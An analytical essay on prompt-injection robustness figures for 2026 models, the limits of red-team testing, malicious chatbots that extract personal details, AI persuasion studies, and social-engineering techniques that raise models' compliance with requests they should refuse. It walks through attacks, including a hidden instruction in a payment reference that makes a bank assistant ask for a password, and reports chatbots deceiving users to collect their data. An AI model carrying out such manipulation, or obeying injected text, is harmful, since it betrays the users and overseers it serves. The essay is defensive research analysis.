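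Developers now report much lower attack success rates than they did a year or two ago. Anthropic reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, rising to 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) compares these rates with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for the previous version, Opus 4.8. On the same test, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

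The results for agents that use a web browser improved even more. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that 31.5 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without extra safeguards and 0.5 per cent succeeded with them. Attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Opus 4.8 figures give reason to be less pessimistic about added defences, since the safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone.

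OpenAI's newest figures, given on 7 October, put GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99 per cent against direct attacks and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The defences therefore failed against 0.01 per cent of direct attacks and 2.87 per cent of indirect ones, an almost 300-fold difference. The 2.87 per cent can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0 per cent, because the two companies used different tests.

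Outsiders have confirmed at least part of the improvement. By December 2026 Gray Swan's tracker included injection results for many models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

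It is not quite an independent replication of Anthropic's result, however. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the test it used for Opus 5 with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI. A stronger check would come from a group that had no part in designing the original test and wrote its own attacks. PromptArmor, a security company, claims to have done something like this. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider and is, by its own account, the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5 per cent success rate against that model contradicts the claim to be the only one, which is a reason to be careful with the other reported successes.

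The improvement has also not reached every model. The tracker gives 94.3 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone can download these models and run them without the maker's safeguards. A general statement about how well chatbots resist injection in late 2026 could be off by a factor of 40, depending on the chatbot.

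### Known tests and new attacks

Models may do better on a test because they have become more secure or because their developers have learned what the test contains. Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their models to help them improve those models. This is sensible, but a later model may then have learned from attacks similar to those in the next test. The organisers reduce this problem by writing new scenarios for each round and keeping the tracker's test items private.

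Fixed tests quickly stop being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the results to be informative. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses and used them to improve its models. Anthropic's figure of 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol came out the same month, so a newer test could still find plenty of weaknesses in that model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had also replaced an older Gray Swan test because its own models were close to a perfect score.

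A defence can pass a known test and still fail against a new attack, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this mode. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, an experienced security researcher, then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time. His sample was small, but even a few successes would have been enough to show that a determined attacker's true success rate was not zero.

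Statistics can show how much a score of zero is worth. If n independent attacks all fail, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate for attacks of that kind is below the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 720 attacks, p is about 0.4 per cent. But those attacks were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent tests. If only the 72 scenarios count, p is about 4 per cent. For the 129 browser scenarios it is about 2 per cent. These limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Rehberger's attack was of a different kind, so his result doesn't contradict the firm's figure, and nobody could have predicted it by running the same 72 scenarios more times.

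Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. The model trained on the larger set did worse against unfamiliar attacks, failing in up to 19 of 40 scenarios, compared with 11 for the other model.

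A gap of that size in 40 scenarios could be partly luck, although the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four comparisons. They think the larger collection was mostly a few tricks reworded thousands of times. Their own training method rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time against an agent trained this way. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 attempts still got through in up to 10 per cent of the hardest scenarios, but most of the 12 defences did worse against adaptive attacks. The agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than it did before the training.

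Falling rates are therefore good evidence that developers have become better at making models resist injection. Some of the gain carries over to attacks new to the model. Contestants wrote fresh attacks for the 2025 competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 17 times as often as Opus 4.5.

There is much less evidence that developers understand why a model resists attacks. If they did, they could predict how well it would resist them in an unfamiliar setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards on. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its resistance, and could say only that the model family and its training seem to matter more.

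Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers didn't look hard enough. The protection from a parameterised query instead follows from how the database works, and designs such as CaMeL are meant to provide guarantees of that sort.

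A bank can still use the rates to choose a model, since 2.3 per cent is clearly better than 94.3 per cent on the same test, but using them to estimate losses is much riskier. Suppose a thief spends 200 euros sending 10,000 customers a two-cent payment with a hidden instruction, and all of them ask their assistant about recent transactions. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent for a single attack, about 20 customers would lose money. If the attack worked 60 per cent of the time, about 6,000 would. The bank can't tell from the published rate which outcome to prepare for, but limiting what the assistant may pay without the customer's approval would reduce the loss in both cases.

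## Whether sounding human creates security risks of its own

An assistant that replied only in figures, with no greeting or apology, would still be open to the attack in David C's bank example, because the weakness comes from how an LLM processes text. Sounding human matters when the attacker needs something from the customer herself, such as a password or a transfer that only she can approve, because she may trust the assistant much as she would trust bank staff.

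The 2023 Reuters story uses "human-sounding" to cover both of these weaknesses, but they need different remedies. A bank can limit the first by withholding the payment tool from the chatbot. That does little about the second, because the customer can still make payments herself.

Training on human writing and human preferences gives a model its friendly manner, and the same training may also teach it to give in to flattery or authority.

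### Chatbots that ask for personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's approach affects what people tell it. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, each combining one of four sets of instructions with one of three freely available models. The models refused direct orders to collect personal information but complied when the instructions gave them a role such as detective.

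| Chatbot | What it did | Personal details obtained | People with confirmed false details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Chatted normally | Very few | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for details | Most | 16 |
| Useful first | Answered the user, then asked | About as many as the direct one | 17 |
| Friendly | Answered, sympathised, told stories about other people, promised confidentiality and asked | Fewer than the two above, more than the ordinary one | 4 |

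The last column covers 40 people whose false answers the researchers confirmed, mostly by comparing the chat with the recruitment platform's records.

Zhan and colleagues judge the friendly chatbot clearly the most effective, because it drew out more information than the ordinary one and people trusted it just as much. But the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for anything, so that comparison mixes the effect of friendliness with the effect of asking. The two blunter chatbots are a fairer comparison because they asked about as often as the friendly one. Compared with them, friendliness reduced how much people disclosed, but it also made people less suspicious and less inclined to lie, which an attacker would probably consider worth getting less information.

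About a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot showed signs of discomfort, and one participant felt "interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the friendly chatbot, although a few people found its human touches artificial, and one told it, "You're just an AI".

People mostly gave away their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income, which is not enough to steal money from a bank account. They were paid volunteers talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, so the trial can't show what they would tell an assistant in their own bank's app. But it suggests that conversation itself leads people to disclose more. Only 24 per cent of people gave any details on a form, compared with more than 90 per cent of those who talked to the three malicious chatbots.

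### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinion further than every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
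| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI as slow and brief as the debaters, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

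AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of information it provides, which is hardly a human quality. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work that also found factual richness more important than tailoring the message to the person, although studies of tailoring disagree. Sounding human could still help a persuader. The slower AI seemed more human, but it also gave people less information, and people felt less understood by it. To isolate the effect of sounding human, an experiment would have to hold the information constant and vary only the AI's manner.

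The information does not have to be true. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. This difficulty in spotting false claims would be more useful to a fraudster than a warm tone.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence. These sums are small and went to a charity, so the result is weak evidence that an AI could talk people out of their savings.

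The effects also faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters for an election campaign, but less for fraud, because the effect only has to last until the victim transfers the money.

### A trusted assistant working for someone else

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a payment reference, telling a bank's assistant to warn the customer that her account is at risk and that she must confirm her password. The attacker doesn't have to write the warning well, because the model can supply fluent English, the bank's usual tone and perhaps a mention of yesterday's supermarket bill. The customer sees the warning come from the assistant she has used all year, not from a stranger. Restrictions on tools, even CaMeL's, offer limited help because the attacker is using the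 customer's own ability to make payments.

Blue41's two-cent transfer showed the first half of this attack on a live product. The account holder was part of the test, so it couldn't show how many customers would fall for the phishing message. Zhan and colleagues studied how people respond to a malicious chatbot, but their participants had no existing relationship with it. The full attack, in which someone hijacks a familiar assistant and its user then follows its instructions, is a fairly safe inference from separate experiments, but they don't establish its success rate.

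A model might refuse to deliver a phishing message. Kowal, Timm and colleagues, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade users on subjects such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. But a phishing message that asks someone to log in again looks nothing like recruitment for a violent movement, so a model that refused every request in that test could still deliver it.

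Telling users they are talking to a machine may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes the chatbot less persuasive, in a test where nearly 96 per cent of its claims passed an accuracy check. A hijacked assistant won't disclose that intent, and the bank can't because it doesn't know about it. The bank could, however, display a fixed notice outside the chat saying the assistant never asks for passwords.

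### Persuading the model

The same question applies in reverse. In 2023, David C proposed "social engineering-like approaches" to testing, and researchers have since tried them systematically.

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues used classic persuasion techniques to raise GPT-4o mini's compliance with requests it should refuse from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent. The team included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book describes the techniques. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), they report a larger study on models that generate reasoning before they answer.

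In 126,000 conversations, researchers asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each technique, they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar prompt that did not.

| Technique | Example | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
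| Unity | The person asking is "your sister", not a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other students commonly ask this | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | Marie Curie is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | The system is about to shut down | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has written out some notes by hand | 24% | 31% |

Overall compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. Every technique increased compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The models' reasoning sometimes included descriptions of the tactic, such as "The user is trying to butter me up".

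The gain matters less for an attacker who can try again. If every request had a 35.3 per cent chance of success, asking twice in separate conversations would work about 58 per cent of the time, more often than one persuasive attempt. Compliance varied widely between substances, so the real benefit of asking twice would be lower. The researchers had also picked substances that the models discussed only some of the time, where persuasion can make the most difference.

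Meincke and colleagues describe the models as "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social pressure as people do, and call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical". However, the largest effect, which came from the commitment technique, has a less human explanation. The prompt in that condition already contains the model's own detailed answer to a similar question, and an LLM tends to continue the pattern in its prompt. Excluding that technique, the average gain is about 12 points.

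In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine models in August 2026, including much newer ones. The door-in-the-face technique is to make an excessive request, let the other person refuse, and then ask for what you wanted. In the original experiment on people, it raised agreement from 16.7 to 50 per cent. Jordan first asked the models to rank every institution of a given kind on a damaging charge and to call anyone who disagreed a fool. After they refused, Jordan asked them to name just one institution, as an opinion.

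| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The technique also worked on three other Claude models, but had no clear effect on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. So it did not significantly increase compliance in any of the three models on which all seven of the other techniques had worked. Jordan's experiment used a different technique and different requests, so it is not a replication, but it is evidence against the idea that LLMs in general respond to persuasion as people do.

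Jordan also found a limit on what the technique can extract. When it was tried on requests from public tests that six of the models had sometimes refused, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 became less compliant. Many of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code, whereas the requests that had worked asked only for an opinion.

A tester can therefore borrow from social engineering, as David C proposed, but can't rely on one set of tricks for every model. These experiments also tested only what a user says directly, so they don't show how a model would respond to an email from a stranger posing as the head of personnel.

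Tool descriptions come closer to that case, because an outsider may write them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, but they give no figures. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had measured the effect a year earlier. The researchers offered models two tools that did the same thing and changed only one description. When they added a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it "whenever possible", GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3 per cent of tasks and the other in 10.5 per cent.

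"Persuasive" may be too human a word for how tool descriptions affect a model's choices. Faghih and colleagues found that rewriting a description in a professional or casual tone made almost no difference across ten models. When two tools had identical descriptions, their order alone led GPT-4.1 to use the first in 80.2 per cent of tasks and the second in 13.6 per cent. The models tested are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. The six agencies' remedy, a standard format for tool descriptions without persuasive language, is easy enough to be worth adopting anyway.

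### What the advice says about trust

The NCSC noticed both kinds of credulity early. On 14 March 2023, five months before the warning that Reuters reported, David C and Paul J wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that LLMs are "often gullible" when asked leading questions. They also wrote, though in a discussion of malware, that LLMs appear convincing whether or not they are right.

Their advice not to put anything sensitive into a public chatbot dealt with a different danger, which was that the company behind it could see the questions and might later leak them. A chief executive's question about how best to lay off an employee could itself give away a secret. Anyone who followed this advice would also have told Zhan's chatbots very little, but the advice doesn't help a bank customer whose assistant already has her account details and is supposed to discuss them.

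Later advice is mostly about accuracy. The NCSC's *AI and cyber security* warns that a model's training data is likely to include incorrect material. In 2023, OWASP called its relevant entry "overreliance", a mistake by the reader, and later renamed it "misinformation", a fault in the text. Neither name suggests an attacker who deliberately exploits the reader's trust.

The six agencies address the problem more directly. They warn that a model may give a plausible answer when it doesn't know the correct one, and they want a person to approve any action with serious consequences. They also list an agent's ability to get round human approval as something to test, but they don't say how. This omission is significant because an agent that can present 37 claims in support of a payment may wear down the person who is supposed to stop it.

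Researchers have studied misplaced trust less than prompt injection as a security problem. Contestants have made hundreds of thousands of recorded prompt injection attempts against named models. Psychologists have run good experiments on persuasion in general, with control groups and thousands of participants. But nearly three years after prompt injection got its name, Zhan and colleagues could still describe their 2025 trial as the first systematic study of chatbots designed to extract personal information. Neither Zhan's team nor Hackenburg's measured how often people would obey a hijacked assistant that they already used and trusted. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and a bank could run the same exercise through its assistant.
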